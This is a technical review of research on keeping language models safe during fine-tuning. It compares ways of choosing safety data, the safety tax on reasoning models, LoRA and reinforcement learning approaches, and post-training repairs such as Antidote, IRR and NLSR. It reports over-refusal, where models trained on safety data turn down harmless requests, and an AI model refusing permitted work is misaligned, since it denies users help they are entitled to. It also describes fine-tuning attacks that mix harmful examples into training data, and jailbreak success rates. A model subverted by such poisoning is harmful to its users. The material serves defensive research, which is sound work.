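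The researchers scored harmfulness with a model trained on human ratings and checked the results with OpenAI's moderation service. They also compared answers themselves without knowing which model had written them. They read 50 answers to malicious instructions from the LLaMA model trained without safety data, and 44 were unsafe. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, fewer than one per batch, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. The larger LLaMA and Falcon showed similar patterns.

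Scores on ordinary benchmarks hardly changed. The first three rows below give accuracy in percent for LLaMA 7B. The last row gives the percentage of answers that another language model preferred to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Test | No safety examples | 500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 77.2 | 77.1 | 77.1 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 34.8 | 34.8 | 34.6 |
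| PIQA (everyday physics) | 79.7 | 79.5 | 79.3 |
| AlpacaEval (written answers) | 30.2 | 34.2 | 33.0 |

The damage appeared on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Bianchi and colleagues tested 50 of these from XSTest, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half with exaggerated caution. The researchers suspect the cause was a lack of harmless requests with alarming words in the training set. Without them, a model can lower its loss by refusing whenever a request contains a word like "shoot" or "kill". The earlier comparison of 256 and 2,048 refusals in Llama-3.1-8B suggests the same.

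The experiment tested the models only on direct requests, and the researchers expected skilled attackers to jailbreak them. They also did not determine whether larger models need more examples, so 500 may not be the right number for a model with 100 times as many weights.

### Questions and instructions

The form of the harmful requests affects what the model learns to refuse. The red-teaming dataset contains mostly questions, such as how to break into a house. Bianchi and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn them into instructions, such as a demand for a step-by-step guide to doing so. They then trained separate models on the questions, on the instructions, and on an equal mixture of both.

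Models trained on safety examples phrased as questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on examples phrased as instructions. A mixture of the two worked about as well as instructions alone. The model with no safety training showed a related gap. It usually gave a safe answer when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it often complied when told to write an argument for the same claim. A safety set should therefore contain the forms of request that users will send, and the test set should contain forms that the training set left out.

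### Choosing examples when the model has a task to learn

A team that adapts an aligned model to its own task can limit the loss of safety during training by adding safety examples to the task data, rather than repairing the model afterward. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) asked which examples to add. They sorted the 2,483 examples in an enlarged version of Bianchi and colleagues' set into four types: refusals of harmful requests, safe but cooperative answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and ordinary answers to harmless requests. The refusals of harmless requests teach over-refusal, even though the set was supposedly clean.

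The researchers added 50 safety examples of one type at a time to 20,000 Alpaca instructions and repeated this ten times. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harmfulness most, and helpfulness stayed about the same with every type. They then chose refusals in equal numbers from each category of harm and compared them with random picks from the whole pool. The table gives the attack success rate of Llama 2 7B on jailbreak prompts, which was about 58% without safety data.

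| Safety examples added | Random | Refusals balanced across types of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Interpolating between the table's rows suggests that about 120 selected examples are as effective as 150 random ones, a smaller saving than the largest gaps between selected and random sets imply. At 500 examples, the difference is less than one percentage point and within the reported uncertainty, and most of the benefit comes from including safety examples, however they are chosen. Over-refusal keeps rising as the set grows. The paper's abstract reports a 41% fall in harmfulness from 0.05% additional data, but the results show that fall with 100 examples, which is 0.5%.

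The main model seems to have been the pretrained Llama 2, which had little refusal behavior to lose. The researchers' smaller test on Llama 3 Instruct better reflects the situation of a team starting with an aligned model. Selecting examples also helped there, but only modestly: with 50 examples, the harmfulness score was 1.14 with balanced refusals and 1.28 with random picks, on the same 0-to-4 scale.

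### When safety data makes a model less safe

Some public safety data makes models less safe. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven tasks, including school mathematics, medical questions, programming and translation. Each task had roughly 7,000 to 10,000 examples. For every hundred of these, the researchers added one safety example from two public collections, BeaverTails and Aegis, or about 70 to 100 per run. The table shows the average attack success rate over the seven tasks and three sets of harmful requests.

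| Safety examples added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, balanced refusals | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, balanced refusals | 6.0% | 5.7% | 32.9% |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

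Training on random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled Llama's attack success rate. Many answers in the collection are not refusals. For instance, one answer to a question about slipping an insect into someone's food is casual talk about serving unusual bugs to a friend. Choosing the examples with the longest answers also raised Llama's rate, to above 50% even with Aegis.

DataRx looks for examples that would correct the model's own mistakes. For each harmful request in the collection, the target model writes an answer. The program then compares this answer with the safe one in the collection, using the model's internal activity:

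1. Run 100 refusals and 100 compliant answers through the model and average the activity for each group in every layer. This gives a refusal centre and a compliance centre.
2. Give any answer a refusal score R, which is its cosine similarity to the refusal centre minus its similarity to the compliance centre, averaged over the layers.
3. Compute the gap R(safe answer) − R(model's own answer), and keep the examples with the largest gaps.

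One example was a request for instructions on defacing Mount Rushmore. The safe answer scored 0.140 and the model's own answer −0.100, a gap of 0.240 that placed the example near the top of the ranking. A request that the model already refuses has a small gap, and the model learns little from it. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this with a simpler test in which every example had the same one-line refusal. Training on requests that a model had answered unsafely left all three models safer than training on requests it had already refused.

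The comparison with random selection makes DataRx look better than it should, because DataRx selects only from refusals of harmful requests and random selection isn't limited to them. Balanced refusals are a fairer comparison, and DataRx still outperforms them in every column. The size of the gain is less certain, since another table in the paper gives 17.2% instead of 13.7% for what appears to be the same Llama setting.

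The collection that examples came from mattered more than how they were selected from it. Random examples from Aegis protected Llama better than the best examples from BeaverTails, and the gap was even larger for Mistral. A team with a poor collection can also rewrite it. Pham and colleagues had GPT-4o mini replace unsafe BeaverTails answers with refusals, which took five hours and cost about $0.70 for roughly 3,000 examples. At every set size, attacks succeeded less often after training on the rewritten answers than after training on answers that BeaverTails had marked as safe.

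### What the added examples cost the task

Task accuracy generally changed by no more than two percentage points in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The largest exceptions were in mathematics with Mistral, whose accuracy on GSM8K fell from 54.4% to 51.2% after training on the examples that DataRx chose from BeaverTails. Over-refusal was a more consistent drawback, and it usually rose as attack success fell, as in the earlier studies.

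Protection also varied between tasks. With Aegis examples chosen by DataRx, Llama's attack success rate was at most 1.2% after training on mathematics, sentence completion, common-sense reasoning or medical questions, but 15.0% after training on code and 10.6% after translation. Rewriting the safety examples to resemble the task data did not solve this; Llama's rate after code training was then 21.5%. Results from a mathematics benchmark are therefore not a reliable guide for a team that trains on code.

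Lowering the learning rate can also reduce the loss of safety at no extra expense. Raising it from 0.00002 to 0.0002 made the loss much larger on most tasks, but also tended to improve task accuracy. Teams that tune only for accuracy will therefore tend to choose the higher, less safe rate.

### Changing the task data instead

Other methods can protect refusal during task training without safety examples. Whether a model refuses depends heavily on the first few tokens of its answer, and ordinary fine-tuning changes which tokens it is likely to start with. *LookAhead Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces that change by showing the model the start of each answer in advance during training.

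In the version that worked best, every training answer begins with "Let's solve this problem," and the prompt includes a statement that it will. The model can copy the phrase from the prompt, so the loss on the first tokens is small and those tokens change the weights very little during training. After training, users send normal prompts without the statement.

The researchers tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K and on summarising conversations. After fine-tuning on the summaries, 69.1% of its answers to harmful requests were safe with the ordinary data and 96.7% with the changed data. Under a jailbreak, the changed data raised the share of safe answers from 30.6% to 56.7%, still far below the original model's 90.3%. The summaries scored about one point lower on a 100-point measure of overlap with human-written ones, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 42.9% to 40.8%. Training took 2.6% longer. The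 method needs no safety data, but the evidence for it comes from one old model, and it can only preserve refusals the model already has.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before its answer. Training it on safety examples can damage its reasoning, even when the examples have nothing to do with mathematics or science. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Safety Tax* and measured it in three 32-billion-weight models built on the same Qwen model.

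They trained each model on 1,000 harmful requests for five epochs, updating all the weights. In one set, called DirectRefusal, every chain of thought was the sentence "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal followed it. The other set came from SafeChain, where a larger reasoning model considers each request at length before responding. The table shows the results for s1.1-32B, with accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500).

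| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With short refusals | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With long safety reasoning | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training had raised the model's accuracy but made it much less safe. Ten minutes of training on short refusals, using eight large GPUs, then nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by more than the reasoning training had raised it. Training on long safety reasoning instead took about 15 minutes and preserved most of the accuracy, but it only halved the number of harmful answers.

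Training on short refusals lowered the other two models' GPQA scores by about 15 percentage points each. After training on long safety reasoning instead, DeepSeek's model lost one point on GPQA, and its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. After the same training, the third model, LIMO, lost eight points and became no safer.

### Why short and long safety reasoning differ

Training on a thousand examples that all contain the same one-sentence thought teaches a model to stop thinking, and no other examples in the set teach it to continue. Examples with long reasoning preserve the habit of thinking before answering, but the model can then reason its way to a harmful answer. When asked for a particular swear word in Spanish, the model trained on long reasoning considered the question at length and listed several, while the model trained on short refusals declined immediately.

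That example also shows how mild a "harmful" answer can be in this test. Many teams might accept some of the answers counted in the 30.8%, so the long examples may be better than the table suggests. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that simple safety reasoning can protect as well as longer reasoning, so a set of examples between these two might also work.

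Huang and colleagues trained only on safety examples, while Bianchi and colleagues had used at least ten ordinary examples for every safety example. Because of this difference, the two experiments don't show that reasoning models are inherently more fragile. Later methods include ordinary problems in the training data again. In *STAR-S* (2026), a model writes its own reasoning about a set of safety rules, and a moderation model keeps only the cases where the first model refused a harmful request or helped with a harmless one. Training then restarts from the original model using these cases, and later rounds add general data with reasoning to maintain ability.

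### Sets of about 1,000 examples

Several teams have built small safety sets for reasoning models. STAR-1 contains 1,000 examples selected from 530,000 harmful requests, with reasoning that refers to written safety policies. R1-ACT contains 959 examples, in which the model works through three steps: understand the request, judge whether it is harmful, and decide how to respond. *R1-ACT* (2025) trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights on a single GPU by applying LoRA to compressed versions of them.

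A set of safety examples may suit one family of models better than another. *Beyond SFT* (2025) points out that DeepSeek-R1 generated the reasoning in STAR-1, which may explain why the set works well on models derived from DeepSeek. Huang and colleagues saw a small accuracy loss when they trained DeepSeek's model on SafeChain, which fits this explanation because a DeepSeek model also generated those examples.

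### Rewriting the examples in the model's own style

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) based a method on this observation in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. If foreign text causes the damage, the target model can rewrite the examples before training. Their program gives the model each chain of thought with the instruction to "express this reasoning in your own words", and does the same for the answer. It keeps the original if the rewritten text exceeds 5,000 tokens or includes comments on the rewriting task.

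They then trained s1.1-7B on the original and rewritten versions of three sets of examples. The "Reasoning" column gives average accuracy on four benchmarks, and the "Safe answers" column gives the average over three sets of harmful requests and jailbreaks. The last column gives results on BeaverTails test questions, scored by a different automated judge. Each arrow goes from the result with the original examples to the result with the rewritten ones.

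| Training set | Reasoning | Safe answers | Harmful answers, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 38.3% | 55.1% |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% → 48.7% | 99.5% → 96.3% | 1.2% → 1.9% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% → 44.1% | 98.4% → 98.1% | 17.1% → 4.8% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% → 42.3% | 98.4% → 98.4% | 40.0% → 39.9% |

Rewriting the examples recovered much of the lost accuracy with two of the sets but little with STAR-1. The best result was still nine points below the original model. For the model with 32 billion weights, average accuracy fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original DirectRefusal examples and to 60.1% with the rewritten ones. But rewriting reduced jailbreak resistance, with safe answers to one set of jailbreaks falling from 91.6% to 82.0%.

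R1-ACT shows the risk of relying on one safety test. The trained model looked almost perfectly safe on the first three sets but gave harmful answers to 40% of the BeaverTails questions. The accuracy figures also need some caution, because Xie and colleagues limited thinking and answer together to 5,000 tokens, which probably cut off many long solutions. On one broad knowledge test, s1.1-7B scored 28.7%, while the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 57.4%.

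Two further experiments support the link between foreign text and lost accuracy. When the researchers raised the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, the model's solutions to mathematics problems grew less similar to its earlier ones, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. When they kept the total at 600 and rewrote a growing share, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both experiments seem to include a run on 600 original examples, yet those runs scored 16.4% and 29.0%, so chance differences between runs may be large. It is still clear that accuracy fell as the number of original examples rose, and using a smaller set is the simplest way to limit the loss.

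### How few examples are enough

Xie and colleagues also tried ten examples from each set. Over-refusal here is the share of harmless XSTest requests the model declined. The untrained model declined none.

| Training set | Safe answers, full set | Safe answers, ten examples | Over-refusal, full set | Over-refusal, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 99.5% | 89.3% | 50.2% | 48.2% |
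| STAR-1 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 50.8% | 69.8% |
| R1-ACT | 98.4% | 88.4% | 18.8% | 56.2% |

Ten examples are hardly enough to teach a model what is dangerous, so it must already have been able to recognize danger. Training mainly made it use that ability when responding. The effect was crude, and the model often answered harmless requests with stock phrases from its training set.

Training on the full R1-ACT set caused much less over-refusal because the set also includes harmless requests, with chains of thought that conclude the request is not harmful and responses that help. This advantage disappeared with the ten sampled examples, which were all harmful requests. This is the most direct evidence for including harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It also shows that a tiny set may be enough to teach a model to refuse, but not to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

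### Training only a LoRA

Restricting training to a LoRA may avoid much of the safety tax. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) trained reasoning models on harmful questions paired with refusals and found that their reasoning ability stayed close to its original level. A rank-1 LoRA was enough, and adapting the middle layers worked best. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) also argues for training a LoRA on safety data alone. It attributes the lost abilities to forgetting and treats safety as one more subject that a separate LoRA can learn.

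Xie and colleagues' results agree in part. They trained a rank-16 LoRA on rewritten DirectRefusal examples, using s1.1-7B compressed to 4 bits per weight. The model gave 98.7% safe answers and averaged 59.2% on the reasoning tests, slightly above the original 57.8%. When they trained the LoRA on the unrewritten examples, all three safety scores matched the untrained model's to the decimal. That training probably failed to take effect, perhaps because its learning rate was a fifth of the one for full fine-tuning, while LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning. The run is therefore weak evidence about whether rewriting is necessary with LoRA.

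LoRA is the sensible first attempt for a team with a reasoning model, because the team can remove the adapter if the model then scores lower on a mathematics test.

### Rewarding good outcomes

Supervised training pushes a model toward an answer someone else wrote, whereas reinforcement learning has the model write several answers of its own, scores them, and makes the better ones more likely. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek reasoning models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights. They first trained each model on 100 examples from STAR-1 so that it would begin by assessing whether a request is harmful. They then used reinforcement learning on 1,000 to 3,000 prompts, with more prompts for the larger models.

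A program checked mathematical answers and ran code to test it. Safety has no such exact test, so GPT-4o graded whether the reasoning assessed the request and agreed with the answer, whether anything in the response was harmful, and whether the answer offered useful advice. The safety rewards are therefore checkable only to the extent that GPT-4o grades well.

To protect reasoning, the method compares the gradient of the safety loss, g_s, with the gradient of the reasoning loss, g_r. If their product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, a step that improves safety would make reasoning worse. The program then removes the conflicting part:

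g̃_s = g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

Suppose the safety gradient g_s is (1, −1) and the reasoning gradient g_r is (0, 1). Their dot product is −1, and the corrected safety gradient is (1, 0), which no longer conflicts with g_r. The correction is guaranteed to protect reasoning only for very small steps. Its effect was modest, as the 7-billion-weight model scored 93.1% on MATH500 with it and 90.6% without it. Leaving out the ordinary reasoning problems lowered the score by the same amount.

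The table compares methods on the 7-billion-weight model. General ability is the average score on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge. A dash means the researchers did not report that score in this comparison.

| Method | General ability | Safe answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 65.5% | 51.7% | 4.7% |
| SafeChain | – | 59.3% | 2.0% |
| R1-ACT | – | 78.8% | 49.3% |
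| STAR-1 | 61.5% | 94.3% | 35.0% |
| SAVeR² without harmless look-alikes | 64.8% | 99.0% | 47.7% |
| SAVeR² with harmless look-alikes | – | 96.1% | 22.3% |

SAVeR² kept accuracy almost unchanged, but the 64.8% appears to come from the version that refused nearly half of the harmless requests. That version's safety scores match those in the paper's main results. Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training set cut over-refusal by more than half but lowered safety by three points. Some of the drop in over-refusal may be specific to the test, because the added prompts came from the same collection as one of the test's three parts.

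Training on STAR-1 lowered general ability by only four points here, compared with a 17-point drop in reasoning accuracy in Xie and colleagues' experiment. The models and benchmarks differ, but a smaller loss would be expected if STAR-1 suits DeepSeek's models. For such a model, supervised training on 1,000 well-matched examples achieves most of the safety gain of reinforcement learning with a much simpler setup. The reinforcement learning ran for up to 160 steps on eight large GPUs and needed GPT-4o to grade the answers. The researchers also applied it to the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, but that took 1,024 processors and is no longer low-cost.

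## Repairing a fine-tuned model by removing weights

A company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data doesn't control what the data contains, but it is responsible for what the models write because it runs them on its own servers. It can mix in safety examples or constrain the training, though these defences depend on how the training goes. Antidote, IRR, NLSR and Safe Pruning LoRA instead remove or replace some of the model's weights after training has ended.

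### Learning rate and epochs

In *Antidote*, Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) tested four earlier defences at different training settings. Vaccine and RepNoise prepare the original model so that harmful examples affect it less during fine-tuning. Lisa alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety data, and keeps the weights close to their earlier values. LDIFS penalises changes in the model's internal activity.

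The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 5,000 examples, 80% of them GSM8K mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful answers, followed by the percentage of mathematics problems solved.

| Learning rate | No defence | Vaccine | Lisa | LDIFS | Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 52.8 / 4.3 | 46.5 / 1.8 | 52.3 / 4.0 | 53.2 / 4.0 | 53.5 / 4.1 |
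| 0.00001 | 80.1 / 23.1 | 79.4 / 25.5 | 64.4 / 13.6 | 59.0 / 5.4 | 65.6 / 17.5 |
| 0.001 | 79.8 / 23.3 | 77.5 / 25.8 | 77.3 / 24.7 | 78.5 / 14.1 | 68.8 / 20.4 |

At the lowest rate, the models learned almost no mathematics. At the highest, they learned the task, but at least 75% of answers were harmful with each of the four earlier defences. Longer training also increased harmful answers, from 55.4% after one epoch to 75.0% after 40 with Lisa, but only from 61.5% to 63.6% with Antidote. A provider therefore can't protect its models just by insisting on low rates and short training, because some tasks need higher rates or longer training.

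The top row also shows that the starting model was already unsafe, since about half of its answers were harmful when its weights had barely changed. Huang and colleagues had aligned it themselves from a pretrained model, using 5,000 safety examples. A repair that only undid the later fine-tuning would have left the share of harmful answers near 50%.

### Removing a weight or removing a change

The weights of a fine-tuned model are the old weights plus a change:

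W = W₀ + Δ

W₀ holds the weights of the aligned model and Δ holds what fine-tuning added. Let D be a grid with a one at every position to delete and a zero elsewhere. Deleting weights and deleting changes then give different results:

- Deleting weights: (1 − D) ⊙ (W₀ + Δ)
- Deleting changes: W₀ + (1 − D) ⊙ Δ

The two differ by D ⊙ W₀, the original values at the marked positions. Suppose fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.80 to 0.77. Deleting the change of −0.03 returns the weight to 0.80, whereas deleting the weight sets it to zero. That shift is about 26 times as large as fine-tuning's, and it removes whatever the weight contributed before fine-tuning.

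If D marks every position, deleting the weights leaves no working model, whereas deleting the changes from fine-tuning restores the original aligned model without the new skill. But deleting the changes requires a copy of the original model and doesn't remove any harmful abilities the original already had.

With LoRA, the change to a matrix is the product BA. Removing the whole adapter from a matrix returns it exactly to W₀. Setting a single entry of B or A to zero removes part of the change in every entry of a row or column.

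### Antidote: the highest-scoring weights on harmful text

Antidote is the simplest of the four methods:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on 2,000 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and compute each weight's Wanda score (its size multiplied by the strength of its input).
2. Mark a fixed share of the weights, starting with the highest scores.
3. Set the marked weights to zero.

Antidote needs no copy of the original model and takes about two and a half minutes on one large GPU. Unlike Orgad and colleagues' method, it has no list of protected weights.

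The main tests used SST2, a task in which the model judges whether a film review is positive or negative. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B without and with the repair.

| Harmful share of the training data | Harmful answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.30% → 52.90% | 95.87% → 93.58% |
| 5% | 76.70% → 61.20% | 95.18% → 93.46% |
| 10% | 79.00% → 61.20% | 95.07% → 93.12% |
| 20% | 79.40% → 64.60% | 95.18% → 93.35% |
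| 50% | 80.20% → 64.50% | 93.69% → 91.74% |
| Average | 73.52% → 60.88% | 95.00% → 93.05% |

Antidote removed roughly half of the harm that the bad examples had added. After training on clean data, where there was little damage to repair, it brought no gain and still lowered accuracy by more than two points. The paper's text gives average changes of 11.56 points for harmful answers and 1.45 for accuracy, but its table gives 12.64 and 1.95. The September 2025 revision still contains this mismatch. For the learning-rate test, the text gives an average accuracy loss of 0.38 points, but the table shows 3.46.

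Classifying sentiment is an easy task, and accuracy fell more on harder ones. On GSM8K, it fell from 21.9% to 16.1%, so the repaired model solved over a quarter fewer problems. On AGNEWS, where the task is to identify the topic of a news article, it fell from 92.7% to 88.0%.

Removing more weights made the model safer but reduced its sentiment accuracy. With 5% of the weights marked, 68.7% of answers were harmful and sentiment accuracy was 94.5%. At 15%, the figures were 58.9% and 91.1%. At 25%, harmful answers fell only a little further, to 57.0%, while accuracy dropped to 80.1%. The paper gives 20% as its default, but its main results match those for 10%.

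Either share is surprisingly large, given that Si and colleagues badly damaged Mistral-7B by removing 3% of its weights in one pass and that Antidote's formula removes the most important weights. The explanation may be that the mask covered only the LoRA matrices. In that case, Antidote deletes parts of a change after all, but that change would include the researchers' own alignment training, which they also did with LoRA.

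### Whether Antidote finds harmful weights

Huang and colleagues repeated the scoring with harmless task examples instead of harmful ones. After pruning, an average of 68.48% of answers were harmful, compared with 67.35% with harmful examples. In another test, they scored weights by size alone, using no examples. This left 72.1% of answers harmful, compared with 69.3% with 1,000 harmful examples. The choice of calibration data therefore changed the result by one to three points, far less than the total effect of pruning.

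Most of the benefit probably comes from removing large or active weights of any kind, which disturbs what the model learned most recently. *Panacea*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), supports this because it starts from the finding that purely random perturbations after fine-tuning can also reduce harmful behaviour. Orgad and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing random weights had no noticeable effect, but they removed at most 0.001% of a model.

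### Antidote on newer models

In *SLDR*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested Antidote on models with much stronger alignment training. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 sentiment examples, 10% of which were harmful.

| Model | Harmful answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 11.4% → 1.6% | 92.4% → 84.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 5.4% → 0.8% | 92.8% → 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 3.2% → 1.9% | 94.6% → 93.2% |
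| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 49.4% → 7.1% | 95.2% → 92.9% |

Antidote left far fewer harmful answers in these tests than in its own paper, partly because these models were safer to begin with. But it reduced Llama 3.1's task accuracy by more than it did in the paper, including a drop from 83.0% to 71.5% on AGNEWS. When Llama 3.1 had been fine-tuned on clean data, Antidote reduced its harmful answers only from 1.6% to 1.5%, while lowering its sentiment accuracy from 92.4% to 84.9%. A provider that ran Antidote on every customer's model would make the harmless ones worse at their tasks with almost no gain in safety.

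Averaged over five proportions of harmful data, Antidote left 1.5% of Llama 3.1's answers harmful with an accuracy of 84.9%, while a repair that trains on a single safety example left 4.1% harmful with an accuracy of 90.6%. These figures come from a paper that promotes a competing repair, so its settings for Antidote may not be the best.

### IRR: the unsafe parts of the change

*Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents IRR ("identify, remove and recalibrate"), a method designed to reset only weights whose change seems to weaken safety. A weight has to meet two conditions to be reset.

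The first test checks whether fine-tuning moved a weight in the less safe direction. The researchers train a copy of the aligned model on 1,000 harmful questions and answers, then subtract the copy's weights from the aligned model's. The result, called the safety vector, gives the safer direction for each weight. If the weight of 0.80 in the earlier example is 0.75 in the harmful copy, the safer direction is upward. Fine-tuning lowered this weight to 0.77, so it becomes a candidate for removal.

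The weight must also matter for refusal. IRR measures this with a Fisher score, computed on the aligned model:

F = average of (∂ log p(refusal | harmful request) / ∂W)²

A weight has a high score when a small change to it would strongly affect the probability of a refusal. IRR resets the highest-scoring share of candidates to their old values.

Some of the deleted changes had also helped with the task. IRR compensates by adjusting the weights it keeps, using the same mathematics as SparseGPT. When it deletes a change Δᵢ, it adds

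−(Δᵢ / [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ) · H⁻¹₍:,ᵢ₎

to the others, where the last factor is column i of H⁻¹. The matrix H records how the inputs vary together on examples of the task, so weights with related inputs can take over some of the lost work.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat on mathematics, code or Chinese instructions, without adding harmful examples. The table gives results before and after the repair.

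| Fine-tuned on | Safe answers to plain requests | Safe answers under jailbreaks | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 80.1% → 99.6% | 35.3% → 79.7% | 43.1% → 42.9% |
| Code | 70.0% → 99.0% | 27.4% → 81.1% | 19.0% → 19.0% |
| Chinese | 90.1% → 98.8% | 56.2% → 85.3% | 36.9% → 37.1% |

Before fine-tuning, the model had given safe answers to 99.95% of plain requests and 83.0% of jailbreaks. IRR thus restored nearly all the lost safety without noticeably reducing performance on the task. After the repair, jailbreaks succeeded about as often as they had on the original model.

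Choosing which changes to delete mattered a great deal. DARE, which deletes changes at random and scales up the rest, left the mathematics model as unsafe as before. RESTA, which adds the safety vector to every weight, made the models about as safe as IRR did but lowered the code score from 19.0% to 14.9%. When Wu and colleagues removed the direction test, IRR reduced task performance much more. Recalibration contributed comparatively little.

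A provider would have to search for a suitable share of candidates to reset for each kind of task. The researchers reset 60% after training on mathematics, 10% after code and 80% after Chinese. With LoRA on Llama 3 8B, they tried only 1% to 5%.

Repairing a LoRA model took 68 seconds with 64 task examples, compared with more than an hour and a half for fine-tuning it. Eight task examples worked as well as 1,000. Wu and colleagues estimate that repairing a model with 70 billion weights would take about 41 minutes. The repair times exclude training the harmful copy and computing the Fisher scores, but a provider can do both once per base model and reuse the results for every customer.

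### NLSR: replacing weights that have drifted

Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, criticise Antidote for removing weights without considering their use in the task. Their method replaces weights with values from a safer reference model instead of setting them to zero. They call the replaced units "neurons", but in their formulas these are positions in the LoRA matrices, not the feed-forward neurons of a transformer.

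The reference is an exaggerated version of the aligned model. Yi and colleagues take one LoRA from supervised safety training (L₀) and one from later preference training such as DPO (Lₐ), and continue in the direction from the former to the latter:

L_ref = Lₐ + 0.9 (Lₐ − L₀)

If a value rose from 0.10 to 0.12 during preference training, the reference has 0.138. The repair then takes three steps:

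1. Find the safety-critical positions. Run safety examples through the reference, keep the strongest patterns in each layer's output, and mark the 20% of positions that contribute most to them.
2. Compare the marked positions in the reference and the fine-tuned model, layer by layer. A low cosine similarity means that fine-tuning has disturbed the layer's safety-critical values.
3. Select layers by a random draw that favours those with low similarity, and copy the reference's values into their marked positions.

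In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3 8B model they had aligned on 1,000 examples for a sentiment task, 1% to 30% of them harmful. NLSR lowered the average share of harmful answers from 61.1% to 22.8% and left task accuracy at about 95%. With 5% harmful examples, NLSR lowered the share from 55.7% to 19.7% in the model trained on AGNEWS and from 53.2% to 15.4% in the one trained on GSM8K. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 51.0% to 55.6%. On the sentiment task, Mistral-7B improved about as much as Llama, but Qwen2-7B's share of harmful answers fell only from 56.3% to 36.4%.

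Unlike Antidote, NLSR depends strongly on which positions it selects. Copying the reference model's values into random positions left 46.1% of answers harmful, compared with 20.4% for NLSR's choices and 56.6% without repair. Choosing positions by Wanda or SNIP scores left about 30% harmful.

The exaggeration matters too. After AGNEWS training, 44.4% of answers were harmful when Yi and colleagues used the ordinary aligned model as the reference, compared with 29.9% when they used the exaggerated one. (The paper's main results give 19.7% for what appears to be the same setting.) Much of the gain therefore comes from making the model safer than it was before fine-tuning rather than from undoing the drift.

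This makes NLSR dependent on good preference training. In a model that had only supervised safety training, it reduced the share of harmful answers from 53.3% to just 46.6%. The method also requires LoRA weights from two stages of alignment, which a developer has but a team that downloads a finished model usually doesn't.

### Safe Pruning LoRA: whole adapters

Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Pruning LoRA*, remove entire LoRA layers and need no examples at all. They use two published versions of a model, such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, and treat the difference between them, M, as the direction of alignment. For each LoRA layer they calculate how much of the change lies outside the space that M spans:

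P = M(MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ

d = ‖Δ − PΔ‖

They convert d into a score called E-DIEM by subtracting the average distance and dividing by the spread between the layers. They then remove the LoRA from the ten layers with the highest scores, which restores the aligned model's weights in those layers.

The conversion uses the same average and spread for all layers, so it keeps their order, and the ten highest scores belong to the layers with the ten largest plain distances. The formulas also have a more serious problem. M is square for the attention matrices of Llama 2, and if the inverse in the formula exists, P then leaves every change as it is, so d is zero in every layer. The experiments must have used a different version of the projection, and anyone who wants to apply the method would need to check the released code.

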